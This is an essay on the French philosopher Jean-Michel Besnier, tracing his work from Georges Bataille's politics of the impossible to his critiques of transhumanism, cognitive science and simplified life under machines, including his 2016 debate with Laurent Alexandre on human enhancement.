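# Jean-Michel Besnier: a French philosopher's path from Georges Bataille to the critique of transhumanism

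## Training, Georges Bataille and the history of philosophy, to the mid-1990s

Jean-Michel Besnier is a French philosopher, born in Caen in 1950 and now professor emeritus at Sorbonne University. Readers interested in artificial intelligence usually know Besnier from French debates about transhumanism, the movement that wants to use science and technology to raise human capacities and overcome illness, ageing and death. Besnier became one of its best-known critics in France with a series of books from 2009 onwards. The same debates also concern posthumanism, which for Besnier means both the thought of what would follow humanity once it had crossed its own limits and a system of values meant to replace humanism. Another of their subjects is the Singularity, the predicted moment when AI becomes autonomous and humans no longer control history. In the 1980s, however, Besnier was studying the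 politics of Georges Bataille, a novelist and essayist of the French avant-garde, and the question of what an intellectual owes to a political cause.

### Education

A biographical notice from the Diocèse de Rouen, *M. Jean-Michel Besnier*, says that Besnier holds the agrégation in philosophy, the competitive examination through which the French state recruits its teachers, and a state doctorate in political science. The state doctorate was the longer and more demanding of the old French doctorates, and France phased it out after a reform in 1984, so Besnier probably began his thesis before then. *Jean-Michel Besnier*, a short profile from IRCAM, the Paris institute for research in music and acoustics, confirms the doctorate and its discipline. Neither notice gives the thesis's date, subject or supervisor, which remain unknown. The 1988 book on Bataille, a work of political thought about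 a writer whom others read for the novels, may have grown out of the thesis, but this is a guess.

### What Bataille thought

Bataille (1897–1962) trained as an archivist at the École des Chartes and worked at the national library in Paris, looking after coins and medals. Alongside that job he wrote works ranging from pornographic fiction, some of it under pseudonyms, to treatises on religion and economics.

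Bataille's economics begins with surplus, whereas most economists begin with scarcity. In his account, an organism or a society takes in more energy than it needs to stay alive. It can use some of the extra to grow, but growth eventually reaches a limit, and the rest has to go elsewhere. It can go into monuments, art, spectacle or sex without procreation, all of which Bataille counted as expenditure without use. It can also go into war, the likely outlet when a society does not recognise that it has anything to waste. Bataille published a first essay on expenditure in 1933 and the full theory, *La Part maudite* (The Accursed Share), in 1949. One of his models was the potlatch, a ceremony of the American Northwest coast in which chiefs outdo their rivals by giving away or destroying wealth.

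Bataille uses "sovereignty" to mean something close to the experience of useless expenditure, which has little to do with the power of states. Jakub Zítko explains in *Searching for the Politics of the Impossible* (2025) that someone who works lives for a later result, whereas a sovereign moment has no purpose beyond itself and hardly any duration. Bataille's usual examples are laughter and ecstasy. Such a moment cannot be an object of knowledge, because while it lasts, the ordinary division between the knower and the known disappears.

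Bataille's idea of the "impossible" comes out of an argument with Hegel, whom he read through the philosopher Alexandre Kojève. In Kojève's version, history is a long project of work and struggle that ends when human beings have built a state and a body of knowledge with a place for everything, including the violence that drove the process. In a 1937 letter to Kojève, Bataille accepted this as a likely supposition, but asked what becomes of "negativity", Hegel's term for the human power to deny and change what is given, when there is nothing left to do. His answer was that some of it remains without a use, as "unemployed negativity". The possible is whatever projects, knowledge and institutions can take in, and the impossible is what is left over. The word fits because nobody can aim at the impossible without turning it into one more project.

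Bataille's politics in the 1930s were left-wing but hard to place. He belonged to a small dissident communist circle until 1934, refused to shake hands with antisemites, and later founded a secret society, Acéphale, and the College of Sociology, a group that studied the place of the sacred in modern life. But in Zítko's account he attached little importance to the difference between fascism and communism, and the German critic Walter Benjamin thought Acéphale's fascination with sacrifice was a "pre-fascist aestheticism". Anyone who looks for a usable politics in these writings, as Besnier does, has to contend with that charge.

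Bataille's most substantial political text of those years is an essay on the psychology of fascism. It divides social life into two parts. The homogeneous part contains everything comparable and useful, with money as the common measure, and each thing in it is valued for serving something else. The heterogeneous part contains what cannot be measured this way, such as violence, madness, eroticism, mobs, and the very poorest and very richest classes. A society keeps its order by excluding the heterogeneous part, much as the conscious mind in Freud shuts out the unconscious, and the state enforces the exclusion. In Bataille's view, Marxism explained politics from the economic base and so considered only the homogeneous part, which left it unable to explain why crowds followed fascist leaders with such fervour. He argued that the leaders drew their force from the excluded part and then combined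 it with the power of an army and a state.

### *La politique de l'impossible* (1988)

Besnier's *La politique de l'impossible* (1988) takes its title, "the politics of the impossible", from a phrase in one of Bataille's letters. Its subtitle, *L'intellectuel entre révolte et engagement*, means "the intellectual between revolt and commitment". Open Library lists it as a 239-page volume published by La Découverte. The book was timely. Michel Surya's biography of Bataille had appeared the year before, Francis Marmande was also writing on Bataille's politics, and the philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy complained in the same decade that readers had not noticed how far Bataille's thought grew out of political unease.

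Zítko's article follows Besnier's argument closely, using the reissue that Cécile Defaut published in Nantes in 2014. It cites passages as late as page 325, well past the end of the 1988 edition. The reissue may have smaller pages, or Besnier may have added material, so some of what follows may appear only in the 2014 edition.

As Zítko presents it, Besnier tries to rebuild a coherent concept from something that Bataille only announced, and late in life. He starts from the analysis of heterogeneity in *La Critique sociale*, the dissident communist review for which Bataille wrote in the early 1930s. Besnier holds that this analysis made the later question of the impossible thinkable. He argues, roughly, that anyone who tries to go to the very end of what is possible is already in politics, because the possible is the domain of projects and institutions. But when a system denies violence, the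 violence comes back, often worse, and the system suffers. The most important case is fascism, which, in Besnier's words, "was able to use people's desire for affective exaltation and fanaticism", a desire that its opponents had neglected. He concludes that philosophy and politics have to help restore a whole human existence and do justice to emotions and values that a rational order treats as parasites.

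The argument so far is a diagnosis, and a fairly persuasive one, because it accounts for the pleasure people took in fascism, which a purely economic explanation leaves out. The remedy is less convincing. If sovereign experience is violent and no institution can absorb it, it is hard to see how a politics could welcome it without doing what the fascists did. The critic Allan Stoekl raised nearly the same question about Bataille in 1985.

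Besnier's answer is literature, a conclusion that Zítko calls strange and then defends. Language is a system, perhaps the plainest one there is, and it both sets limits and is bound to overstep them. Literature consists only of language, yet for Besnier it seems to be driven by the wish to say what lies outside words and syntax, such as silence, death and the impossible. It fails because even a page about silence is made of words, but by seeing that failure the reader sees where the limit lies. On Besnier's reading of Bataille, politics should likewise aspire to lead outside itself.

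Zítko takes this further than the passages quoted from Besnier. Under fascism only the leader was sovereign, and everyone else obeyed. Literature opens the same rupture to anybody, and Zítko supports this with a line Bataille liked from the poet Lautréamont, that everyone should make poetry. A politics on this model would still be a system of laws and institutions, but some of those institutions would lead people to moments that exceed them. Zítko concedes that no truly open system exists and that the search for one cannot succeed.

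It is unclear how much politics is left by then. Neither Besnier, in the passages that Zítko cites, nor Zítko names an institution that would meet the description, and without one the politics of the impossible is closer to an attitude than to a programme. Bataille's own writings also pose a difficulty for Besnier's reconstruction. In his 1937 letter to Kojève, Bataille considers whether unemployed negativity might turn itself into a work of art, and adds that this usually "is not a good answer" to the end of history. Zítko quotes the remark without discussing it. Bataille may well have changed his position by the 1950s, when the essays on literature and evil appeared, but in that case the late concept developed less directly from his thought of the 1930s than Besnier's reconstruction requires. Bataille said in *L'Expérience intérieure* (1943) that maturity had come with giving up the collective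 activities of the pre-war years for solitary reflection. Koichiro Hamano, in *Georges Bataille · l'abandon de l'écriture*, finds a real about-face between the two periods, above all on how a person relates to others, whereas Besnier puts more weight on the continuities.

### The intellectual, and Sartre

This kind of intellectual refuses to put thought at the service of a cause but is not neutral. Bataille admired Nietzsche for siding with neither left nor right, and Zítko thinks the description fits him too, with the reservation that Bataille's attacks on fascism were fierce and often personal.

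The word "engagement" in Besnier's subtitle brings Jean-Paul Sartre to mind. After the war, Sartre held that writers always take sides, whether or not they mean to, and that they should do so knowingly, using prose to act in the world. Bataille took a nearly opposite view in a letter to the poet René Char on the incompatibilities of the writer. He argued that an authentic writer cannot shape a work to serve social utility, and that writing has no share in sovereign truth to the extent that it is useful. They therefore disagreed about more than which party to support. Sartre asked what a book does, while Bataille thought that a book useful in that sense had already given up what made it literature. Bataille's position has an obvious drawback, since there were things that badly needed doing in 1936 or 1943.

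Sartre and Bataille had clashed before Sartre fully worked out his theory of commitment. In 1943 Sartre reviewed *L'Expérience intérieure* and dismissed Bataille as a "new mystic". Zenkine (2013), in *Deux nouveaux mystiques*, revisits the quarrel and finds more common ground than the insult suggests, because both men took ecstatic experience seriously, outside any religion, though they differed over how to interpret it and write about it. It is harder to say how Besnier treats Sartre in detail, since Zítko's article never mentions Sartre and the contrast drawn here rests on Bataille's letter and on the subtitle.

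### Readers, a reissue and later work on Bataille

The book found readers outside literary studies. Yvon Grenier (1989), then at the University of Pittsburgh, reviewed it for the journal of the Canadian Political Science Association, and the Library of Congress classified it under sociology. *Towards a Politics of the Sacred* (1997), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, also took a political approach to Bataille, arguing that even his interwar writings on eroticism and human sacrifice were political interrogations of French and European institutions. Besnier had similarly found politics in texts that do not look political at first sight.

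Besnier kept working on Bataille after 1988. The publisher's list of contributors to Carolyn Bailey Gill's collection *Bataille: Writing the Sacred* (1995) includes Besnier with Stoekl, Denis Hollier and Susan Suleiman, some of the main names in English-language Bataille scholarship. It gives Besnier's affiliation as the University of Technology of Compiègne, the engineering university where Besnier had taught since 1988. The Nantes reissue followed in 2014. Two years later Besnier was one of two rapporteurs, the outside examiners who report on a French thesis before its defence, for Cha (2016), *La Trahison chez Georges Bataille*, a Paris doctorate on betrayal, sovereignty and literature. Universities evidently still regarded Besnier as a Bataille specialist nearly thirty years after the book.

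### The history of philosophy, *Esprit* and *L'Express*

In 1993 Grasset published Besnier's *Histoire de la philosophie moderne et contemporaine*, which later appeared in the mass-market paperback series Livre de poche. The Polytechnique Insights profile *Jean-Michel Besnier* lists this book first, followed only by titles from 2006 onwards, and omits his book on Bataille.

Besnier also worked as an editor and journalist while writing his books. According to the Diocèse de Rouen, he sat on the editorial committee of *Esprit* from 1989 to 1996. The Catholic philosopher Emmanuel Mounier founded this monthly review of ideas in 1932, in the same period as the Bataille articles Besnier had been studying, but in a very different intellectual circle. The diocese's notice also says that Besnier wrote for the weekly news magazine *L'Express* for several years, without giving dates. He continued to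 work on political theory, and the CNRS Éditions catalogue page *Jean-Michel Besnier* credits him, Erika Appelbaum and Alexandre Dorna with an early double issue of the journal *Hermès* on individuals and politics.

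## Teaching posts, cognitive science and public roles, from 1988 to retirement

Besnier started teaching at the University of Technology of Compiègne (UTC) in 1988, the year his book on Bataille was published. Gratreau, Fenoy and colleagues present this engineering university as a rare exception in a system that mostly leaves philosophy out of courses on contemporary problems. Besnier stayed until 2001, first as a lecturer and then as a professor. According to Polytechnique Insights, he also headed the department of Technology and Human Sciences for three years. The biographical note to his *Des identités en question* (2008) gives the dates as 1997–2000. From 1990 to 1997 he also ran a course called "Humanism and Modernity" at another engineering school, the École Centrale de Paris.

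*L'héritage de Bernard Stiegler au sein de COSTECH* (Lenay and Levillain, 2021) discusses the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's arrival at Compiègne and the growth of a "Compiègne school", whose members hold that technology is constitutive of human thought. Roughly, this means that some kinds of memory and reasoning are impossible without technologies such as writing. It is unclear whether Besnier had any part in this school. He seems to have come to the subject of technology through cognitive science.

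### CREA

In 1989 Besnier joined the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée (CREA), a laboratory of the École polytechnique and the CNRS, the French national research body. He remained a member for about twenty years. Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher trained in mathematics, had founded CREA in 1982 with Jean-Marie Domenach, a former editor of *Esprit*. Besnier also joined the editorial committee of *Esprit* in 1989, so Domenach may have been the link between the two, but this is speculation.

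CREA was best known for cognitive science, which draws on psychology, neuroscience, computer science and philosophy to study the mind as something that processes information. Dupuy (2013), in *Je n'ai eu qu'un guide dans ma vie intellectuelle : ne pas m'ennuyer*, calls the laboratory the cradle of cognitive science in France, but insists that its work included moral, political and economic philosophy from the start. Some members worked on John Rawls's theory of justice, and others used René Girard's anthropology to criticise the foundations of economics. These subjects all involved modelling, which means representing a piece of reality by a formal structure simple enough to reason about. An early public seminar treated Hobbes, Rousseau, Marx and Keynes as makers of models so that participants could compare them. A philosopher with a doctorate in political science could therefore fit in at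 CREA.

Dupuy also criticizes cognitive science, the field that CREA helped to establish. He traces it back to cybernetics, the project of John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and others in the 1940s to build a science of the mind from notions such as information and feedback. In his view, the cyberneticians treated biology, psychology and anthropology as territory to conquer and had little interest in dialogue. He thinks cognitive scientists have inherited this ambition and want to rebuild the study of human beings as if nobody had thought about it before them. He describes CREA as a productive failure. He never got the psychologists of reasoning to work with the economists of rationality, but he believes that great things came out of the disorder.

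Besnier's job at CREA was probably to interpret cognitive science for others and to ask what it meant for older questions about consciousness and the self. There is no sign that he built models, and in the 2008 lecture he calls himself an observer of scientific events who is not a scientist. In 1990 he created a series on cognitive science at La Découverte, the publisher of his book on Bataille, and in 1995 a philosophy series at Hatier. In *L'avenir du posthumanisme ou les limites de l'humain*, Besnier (2023) adopts Dupuy's observation that engineers have given up Descartes's ideal of mastery for one of "non-mastery". In this view, engineers are sorcerer's apprentices by vocation who now try to be surprised by what they make.

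### Sloterdijk, Habermas and the word "posthumanism"

Besnier says he discovered the word "posthumanism" in 1999 through "Rules for the Human Park", a lecture the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk gave at a commemoration of Martin Heidegger's *Letter on Humanism*. As Besnier summarises the lecture, Sloterdijk thought humanism was out of date, partly because the history of the twentieth century had made it untenable, and partly because books no longer give a culture its structure in a digital age. Humanism had grown out of a literate class whose members read the same texts and wrote to one another about them. Sloterdijk concluded that people should help a new system of values to emerge, based on digital media.

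Jürgen Habermas objected that anyone who follows the digital this far will soon have to stop defining a human being as a subject and accept beings produced by technology, such as clones. It is hard to see how a clone, programmed by another person, could acquire the autonomy that defines us. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), Habermas argued that people whose parents chose their genes may be unable to regard themselves as the sole authors of their own lives. Parents also shape children by raising them, but grown children can challenge and revise their upbringing in a way they cannot with their genes.

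Besnier gave this account more than twenty years after the dispute, and it emphasises digital technology. In Germany in 1999, the scandal was mostly about genetics. Sloterdijk had described humanism as a way of taming people through reading, then raised the possibility of prenatal selection, which reminded critics of eugenics. Habermas's objection fits that part of the lecture better than the part about books, because a genetic engineer would choose another person's traits, which a screen does not do.

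The encounter did not immediately change what Besnier wrote about. His 1999 book was about wisdom, and his first book on the posthuman, *Demain les posthumains*, came ten years later.

### Writings on knowledge, 2005 to 2008

In between he wrote mainly about knowledge. *Les théories de la connaissance* (2005), a short book in the Que sais-je? series, responds to the charge that scientists are sorcerer's apprentices. The biologist Pierre Boistard quotes this response in his preface to Théry, Besnier and Hirsch's *Éthique et recherche* (2011). Besnier hopes that the study of knowledge can help to control the misuse of technology and restore the confidence of citizens, who expect a democracy to balance knowledge and power. He sees examining how scientists make discoveries and organise their community as campaigning for the Enlightenment ideals of reason and moral progress. He adds that scientific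 objectivity, properly understood, expresses the "intersubjectivity" of scientists. Presumably he means that a result is objective because researchers who can criticise one another have come to agree on it.

Besnier's *La Croisée des sciences* (2006) covers a wider range of subjects, from time, infinity and matter to astrophysics and brain research. Its publisher, Seuil, says it is not philosophy of science as universities define the subject. Besnier is more interested in how scientific pictures of the world affect people's beliefs, behaviour and decisions than in what justifies a theory. The physicist Gérard Toulouse chaired a public discussion of the book in Paris that June. The opening question in the invitation, the Musée des arts et métiers' *Paroles d'auteurs* (2006), is whether science and philosophy need to be reconciled at all.

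Besnier's tone had darkened by the lecture *Des identités en question*, which he probably gave in 2007. He starts from the idea that knowing something means identifying it, by bringing what was foreign under a concept. Concepts need borders, he argues, and scientists are now removing them. His main example is NBIC convergence, the joining of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which he presents as a vast American programme. In 2005 he had answered the charge about sorcerer's apprentices, but here he makes it himself, saying that people who rearrange matter atom by atom do not know exactly what will result. He also points out that the human genome differs from the chimpanzee's by only one or two per cent, and that even "species" may be just a convenient way of classifying individuals.

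Besnier's years at CREA show most clearly in what he says about cognitive science. Descartes thought that consciousness and language set human beings apart from animals and machines. David Hume replied that the self is a fiction, like a stage across which perceptions pass, and many cognitive scientists now agree with him. Besnier's favourite among them is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls the self a "centre of narrative gravity", a point that a brain invents to hold its story together. Dennett asks people to swallow their saliva, which nobody minds, and then to imagine spitting it into a clean glass and drinking it, which disgusts them. The disgust has no rational explanation, and Dennett takes it as evidence of a very old habit, present even in an amoeba, of distinguishing oneself from everything else.

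Other researchers find cognition in ants and plants, or hope to build machines that monitor themselves and to call the result consciousness. Besnier concludes that if humans, animals and machines differ only in degree, any claim to a separate human identity will appear "arbitrary and violent". A difference of degree need not be arbitrary, as the gradual change from day to night shows. But Besnier is predicting how the claim will look to a culture that has absorbed the science, which is more plausible.

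### The Sorbonne and two ethics committees

By then Besnier had moved to Paris IV, the Sorbonne, probably when he left Compiègne in 2001. He held a chair in the philosophy of information and communication technologies and ran a master's course in editorial consulting and knowledge management. He also directed the research team "Rationalités contemporaines" (contemporary rationalities).

An undated notice from the Diocèse de Rouen lists the chair together with Besnier's seats on two ethics committees. It probably describes his positions at some point between August 2002, when the CNRS created one of the committees, and 2007, when his term on the other ended.

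COMEPRA, the committee that ended in 2007, advised INRA, the national institute for agricultural research. INRA's president set it up when research on animal cloning led to the birth of a heifer called Marguerite, according to the institute's *Ethique & recherche finalisée* (2008). Biomedical ethics did not apply directly to farm animals and crops, so the members had to work out which questions to ask. From 2003 they also advised Ifremer, the marine research institute. A later committee, the Comité d'éthique Inra-Cirad-Ifremer, mentions two of their opinions, on biotechnology in oyster farming and on genetically modified organisms. According to Éditions Quæ's *Ethics and Research*, the members' work on genetically modified organisms led them to consider what "genetic progress" means, drawing on anthropology and even theology. Besnier's contribution to either opinion is unknown.

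He did sign a chapter about the experience in *Éthique et recherche*, which came out of a debate in February 2008. Its first part is titled "Pour une éthique de la discussion", the usual French name for the moral theory of Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free discussion. The title and the remark about intersubjectivity suggest that Besnier stood closer to Habermas than to Sloterdijk. Discussion proved difficult in practice. The members feared that they had not found people in the laboratories to carry their thinking further, and the organisers of the debate asked whether a research institute should have its own ethics committee at all.

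The other committee, COMETS, does similar work for the CNRS. According to COMETS's *CNRS ethics committee*, it issues brief declarations of principle and longer opinions that members discuss and approve in plenary session. One opinion, close to Besnier's own concerns, made eight recommendations on nanotechnology in October 2006, including a debate between scientists, policy makers and the public, according to Times Higher Education's *France's CNRS ethics committee publishes nanotechnology recommendations* (2006). INRA lists Besnier as a COMETS member in February 2008, but he may have joined after that opinion.

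### The research ministry

Besnier also belonged to MURS, an association for scientific responsibility, and helped to organise its European conference on science and society in late 2008 (MURS, *Remerciements*, 2009). His closing speech, in Besnier and Jouzel's *M.U.R.S. Proposals for the Future* (2009), is a good guide to his views just before he entered government.

The theme was the American journalist Thomas Friedman's claim that the world is becoming flat, with everything accessible and interchangeable. Besnier argues that the heirs of the Enlightenment cannot simply deplore this, because they wanted equal rights and knowledge for all, which already implied a world without divides. Digitalisation has brought that world about by making everything commensurable. The description resembles Bataille's homogeneous society, though Besnier does not mention Bataille. Besnier thinks we still have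 responsibility, and warns against handing it over to globalisation or to a "collective intelligence" that is supposed to emerge from the network. He says people should at least consider disconnecting, since cyberspace exists only because we use it, and "if we stop doing this, it deletes itself". That would be true if everybody stopped at once, but someone who disconnects alone loses the services and leaves the network as it was.

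Besnier was scientific director for science and society at the research ministry, in the directorate that prepares policy on research and innovation. He held the post from July 2009 to April 2011, according to Polytechnique Insights, but it is hard to establish what he did there. He had previously sat on the Conseil supérieur de la recherche et de la technologie, which advised the minister, and on a UNESCO commission on science and society.

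### Museums, books and radio

Most of his other public roles involved bringing research to a wider public. By 2008 he sat on the scientific council of the Cité des sciences et de l'industrie, a science museum in Paris. He later joined the scientific council of IHEST, an institute that runs courses on science and society for senior people in public life, business and the media. He also served two terms at the Centre national du livre, the public body that gives grants to authors and publishers, and chaired its commission for scientific and technical literature. One term had probably ended by early 2008, when the note to his lecture described him as a former member. The other came later, since an IRCAM profile that mentions a 2016 book lists him as a current member.

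From 1996 to 2000 he contributed regularly to two programmes on the public radio station France Culture, *Le Banquet* and then *Philambule*. The Rouen notice and the 2008 note both give these dates in nearly the same words, so they probably come from a single text. He also wrote columns for special issues of *Sciences et Avenir* and *Le Nouvel Observateur*, and was deputy editor of the communication research journal *Hermès* under the sociologist Dominique Wolton. In 2013 he and Jacques Perriault edited its issue on interdisciplinarity, which contains the interview with Dupuy.

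Besnier combined his work on communication and on enhancement at the CNRS Institute of Communication Sciences, where he was scientific director of a research cluster on connected health and the augmented human. The dates are uncertain. The psychoanalyst Cristina Lindenmeyer belonged to a cluster of almost the same name, presumably the same one. She gives an idea of its concerns in *L'humain augmenté et ses symptômes*, where she accepts that prostheses and brain implants give patients previously unimaginable treatments, but argues that they also bring a "technologised dependence".

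## Books and arguments on the posthuman, 2009 to 2019

### *Demain les posthumains* (2009)

Hachette Littératures published Besnier's *Demain les posthumains* ("Tomorrow the posthumans") in 2009. Polytechnique Insights gives "Fayard 2010", but Tavangarrizi's Quebec master's thesis, *Analyse de la problématique des arguments moraux entre le transhumanisme et l'humanisme* (2011), quotes the 2009 Hachette edition page by page. Fayard belongs to the same publishing group, so the later date may reflect a transfer. A Pluriel paperback followed in 2012. The subtitle, a question about whether the future still needs us, probably echoes the computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

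The technical background is again NBIC convergence, the idea that control at the smallest scale will let researchers combine four fields, which work on atoms, genes, bits and neurons. In 2003 Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited a report of nearly 500 pages on it for the US National Science Foundation. Its examples include implants for seeing in the dark and oxygen reservoirs in the blood that would help someone survive a heart attack. Besnier thinks the programme "dematerialises" whatever it studies, since an organism described as a flow of information no longer seems to need its body. In Tavangarrizi's summary of the book, the main aims are to end birth, illness and death.

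Besnier later called the report transhumanism's roadmap and, in the 2023 lecture, its "breviary". This overstates its role, because the report gave official weight to hopes already circulating. *Entre le désir d'améliorer l'homme et la peur de le perdre* (Roux, 2017), a talk by a representative of the French transhumanist association, traces the movement to California in the late 1970s and dates the World Transhumanist Association to 1998.

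Much of the book concerns the cyborg. The word first described a person linked to self-regulating devices, then a hybrid with electronic prostheses inside the body, and finally a human being, perhaps reduced to a brain, coupled to machines of any size. Besnier finds a paradox in the wish to leave the body entirely. People want to leave it because it limits their desires, but desire needs a body, so leaving it would end desire. He attributes the wish partly to fatigue. Following the French critic of technology Jacques Ellul, he thinks people envy machines for their power much as they envy animals for their untroubled lack of awareness.

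Tavangarrizi groups Besnier with Francis Fukuyama as a radical humanist who opposes enhancement in the name of human dignity and a fixed biological condition. The summary of the 2012 paperback of Besnier's *Demain les posthumains*, however, describes a "widened humanity" that could include animals, robots and cyborgs, and an ethics freed from the myths of classical humanism, which "might well prove necessary" in today's world.

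The summary is probably the better guide to the book's questions. Tavangarrizi often writes that Besnier "presents" the arguments of humanists, and several of the most alarming passages in the thesis come from writers Besnier quotes. One of these, in which people have become mere neurons of the planet, is a commonplace that Besnier reports to show that it no longer shocks anyone. But the summary is also meant to sell the book. A posthumanist ethics can also be necessary without being welcome, because if people are going to live among robots that imitate feeling, somebody has to work out how to treat them. Besnier seems to have been quite worried as he explored that problem in 2009. By the 2023 lecture, he was saying plainly that a posthuman future is not desirable.

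### *L'homme simplifié* (2012)

*L'homme simplifié* ("Simplified man") deals with machines that people already use. Fayard published it in 2012, and it won a prize from the Nouveau Cercle de l'Union that year. Its subtitle refers to the "star-key syndrome". *Humain trop inhumain*, a review in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du médecin, describes the book's opening. Someone phones a service, listens to Vivaldi for a quarter of an hour, and then hears an automatic voice that tells the caller to say certain words or press the star key. The system accepts only the answers its designers foresaw, even if the caller's problem is complicated. Besnier takes this as a model of life with administrative software, biometric scanners and other systems that leave people nothing to do but react.

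Besnier distinguishes simplicity from simplification. He sees nothing wrong with wanting a simpler life, but he argues that simplification removes distinctions people need, as when text messages lose their syntax or "friend" covers both a companion and an online contact. He also argues that humans left the animal condition through language and technique together, and that technique is now removing ambiguity and depth from language.

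*Individu et platitude*, an undated text from 2010 or later, develops the social side of the same argument. Besnier argues that people who communicate mainly through networks come to see themselves as transmitters and receivers, and that the number of messages matters more to them than the meaning. Enthusiasts compare the internet to a planetary brain in which each connected computer acts as a neuron. Besnier asks how it feels to be the neuron, since a brain can lose one without noticing. He quotes the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, for whom immorality begins when people say that someone else can take my place. Call centre staff could be anywhere and anyone could replace them, so Besnier again turns to the call centre, here as the emblem of Thomas Friedman's flat world, which he had discussed in his 2008 speech.

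Besnier sees self-abasement in transhumanism, as well as the arrogance that critics usually accuse it of. People who feel that their own inventions have overtaken them make themselves "very small", he writes, and beg the machines to carry them into the posthuman. The two accusations are compatible, since people can believe the movement's arrogant promises while thinking very little of humanity.

Besnier's evidence is thin, however. One of his main examples is a Swiss press profile of Susan Conza, an autistic company director whose employees prefer email to the telephone and want clear instructions. Besnier warns against treating autistic people as the model of a future species suited to computers. But one profile cannot show that society is moving in that direction, and an office without telephones may simply suit people who would struggle to work elsewhere. Similarly, a telephone menu irritates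 callers by limiting what they can say for ten minutes, but Besnier's argument depends on the stronger claim that such habits carry over into conversations between people. He gives examples of this but no measurements. He still held to the claim in an interview for the weekly *La Vie*, telling Labroux-Satabin (2017) that people might accept a narrower humanity by letting AI in everywhere.

### The debate with Laurent Alexandre (2016)

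Laurent Alexandre, a surgeon by training and an entrepreneur, wrote *La mort de la mort* ("The death of death"). Roux counts him among the convinced transhumanists who avoid the word because of its reputation. *Les robots font-ils l'amour ?* (Alexandre and Besnier, 2016) is a dialogue on twelve questions. Dunod reissued it in paperback in 2024. In a joint prologue, the two men call their disagreement fundamental but agree that reasoned discussion is valuable and that technique is neither good nor bad in itself, since everything depends on how people choose to use it. The second point is hard to reconcile with *L'homme simplifié*, in which machines change their users, whatever those users intend.

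The first exchange is about whether to improve the human species. Alexandre begins with blindness. One French person in three will develop age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the centre of the retina. He expects electronic implants, stem cells and gene therapy to treat such diseases, and sees no reason to do without them. Besnier does not want to do without them either, but he asks whether people must therefore accept everything they are able to do. He cites a maxim he attributes to the physicist Dennis Gabor, that whatever is technically feasible deserves to be done, whatever the ethical consequences. Besnier thinks that believers in an all-powerful market follow this rule in practice, and that ethics committees, two of which he had sat on, struggle to resist it.

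Alexandre replies that in the long run there will be no clear line between repairing people and enhancing them. He predicts that nobody will send a blind person to prison in 2080 for wanting an artificial retina that gives better sight than a normal eye. He adds that a vaccinated person is already augmented. This is a good argument against a law that permits all repair and forbids all enhancement. It is a weaker argument against the distinction itself, because a blurred line can still have clear cases on either side, such as a hip replacement (repair) and a new sense (enhancement).

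Besnier moves the discussion to what a human being is. The only definition he finds beyond dispute is Rousseau's, that humans are perfectible. They are born unfinished and have to go on improving themselves, whereas animals are at birth what they will be at death. Alexandre calls this out of date, because researchers have raised the intellectual abilities of mice by giving them segments of human DNA or human brain cells. This does little to weaken Rousseau's idea, because he meant a capacity to develop one's own faculties, and the mice were altered by people. Besnier does not make this reply, but remarks instead that "improving the species" has another, historically compromised name, eugenics.

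Alexandre agrees, and says society is already on a eugenic slide. By his figures, 97 per cent of pregnancies in which the fetus is diagnosed with Down's syndrome end in a medical termination. He predicts that sequencing will soon detect thousands of conditions from a sample of the mother's blood, and that embryo selection will turn the elimination of the worst into a choice of the best. He says he regrets this. Here he argues less that enhancement is good than that nobody will stop it, but even a correct prediction does not settle whether people should try to stop it.

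Besnier's fullest answer comes from Plato's *Protagoras*. In the myth, Prometheus gives humans fire and the technical arts, but they would have perished with these alone. Zeus therefore sends Hermes with the art of politics, which Besnier explains as language for arguing, deliberating and deciding what to do with technical possibilities. This stretches the text a little, because Plato's humans work out speech for themselves before Zeus intervenes, and Hermes brings them respect for others and justice. The original arguably helps Besnier more, since it implies that even people who can talk need something further to live together. He adds that this position cannot place him among the "obtuse technophobes". The label would be hard to apply to him, since he says in the same exchange that modern people are naturally technophile and dismisses the Amish ideal as folklore.

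Alexandre then turns to intelligence, reporting that only 13 per cent of French people approve of raising children's IQ by acting on the fetus, compared with 38 per cent of Indians and 39 per cent of Chinese. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that embryo selection could add 60 points to a country's IQ within decades. Countries that did this would quickly become the masters. Besnier feels "completely foreign" to this fetish for IQ. He thinks it rests on too narrow an idea of intelligence and reduces people to something measurable.

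That is a reason not to rank people by IQ, but it does not answer the argument about competition, because a crude measure might still track abilities that win markets or wars. Deprez gives a better reply in *Humain, transhumain*, a January 2018 review for *La Vie des idées* of a book by the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. Transhumanists promise everyone the right to remain unenhanced, but where people compete for jobs, that freedom may be purely formal and hide an obligation to keep up. If so, the pressure Alexandre describes is an objection to transhumanism.

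### The essay on birth (2019)

In his May 2019 essay *L'offensive transhumaniste contre la naissance*, Besnier turns to the start of life. He says ethics is more than a calculation of benefits and drawbacks. For him, as for Aristotle, it is about what it takes to live well, alone and with others. He borrows an image from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who explained our duty to a vulnerable nature by the way adults respond to a newborn, who is fragile, needs protection, and still has every possibility open.

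In Besnier's account, transhumanists instead see birth as the first sign of human limits, because nobody chooses to be born, or chooses the body and the date. He connects this with Promethean shame, the German philosopher Günther Anders's term from the 1950s for the inferiority people feel before the machines they have made. Anders's example was a friend who hid his hands at an exhibition of machines, ashamed of having been born instead of made, with parts that nobody had designed. Besnier returned to Anders in the 2023 lecture and added the "malaise of singularity", where "singularity" means being unique and has nothing to do with AI. A dying man had asked Anders whether he could be preserved like tinned fruit, because people, unlike industrial products, have no spares.

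Besnier next draws on Hannah Arendt, who was married to Anders until 1937. In *The Human Condition* (1958), she described people rebelling against the existence they were given, a "free gift from nowhere", and wishing to exchange it for something they have made themselves. Besnier concludes that contemporary societies want to replace birth with fabrication. He sees assisted reproduction as part of this tendency because it corrects nature and opens the way to a child made to order. The posthuman would go further and come from cloning and an artificial womb.

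Fabricating children frees the people who make them, but a child from an artificial womb has no more chosen to exist than any other child. If anything, the child depends more on what others decided, as Habermas had argued about genetic programming. So the technology cannot deliver what Besnier says its supporters want. He could have used this against them, but he writes as though replacing birth would really remove the passivity of being born.

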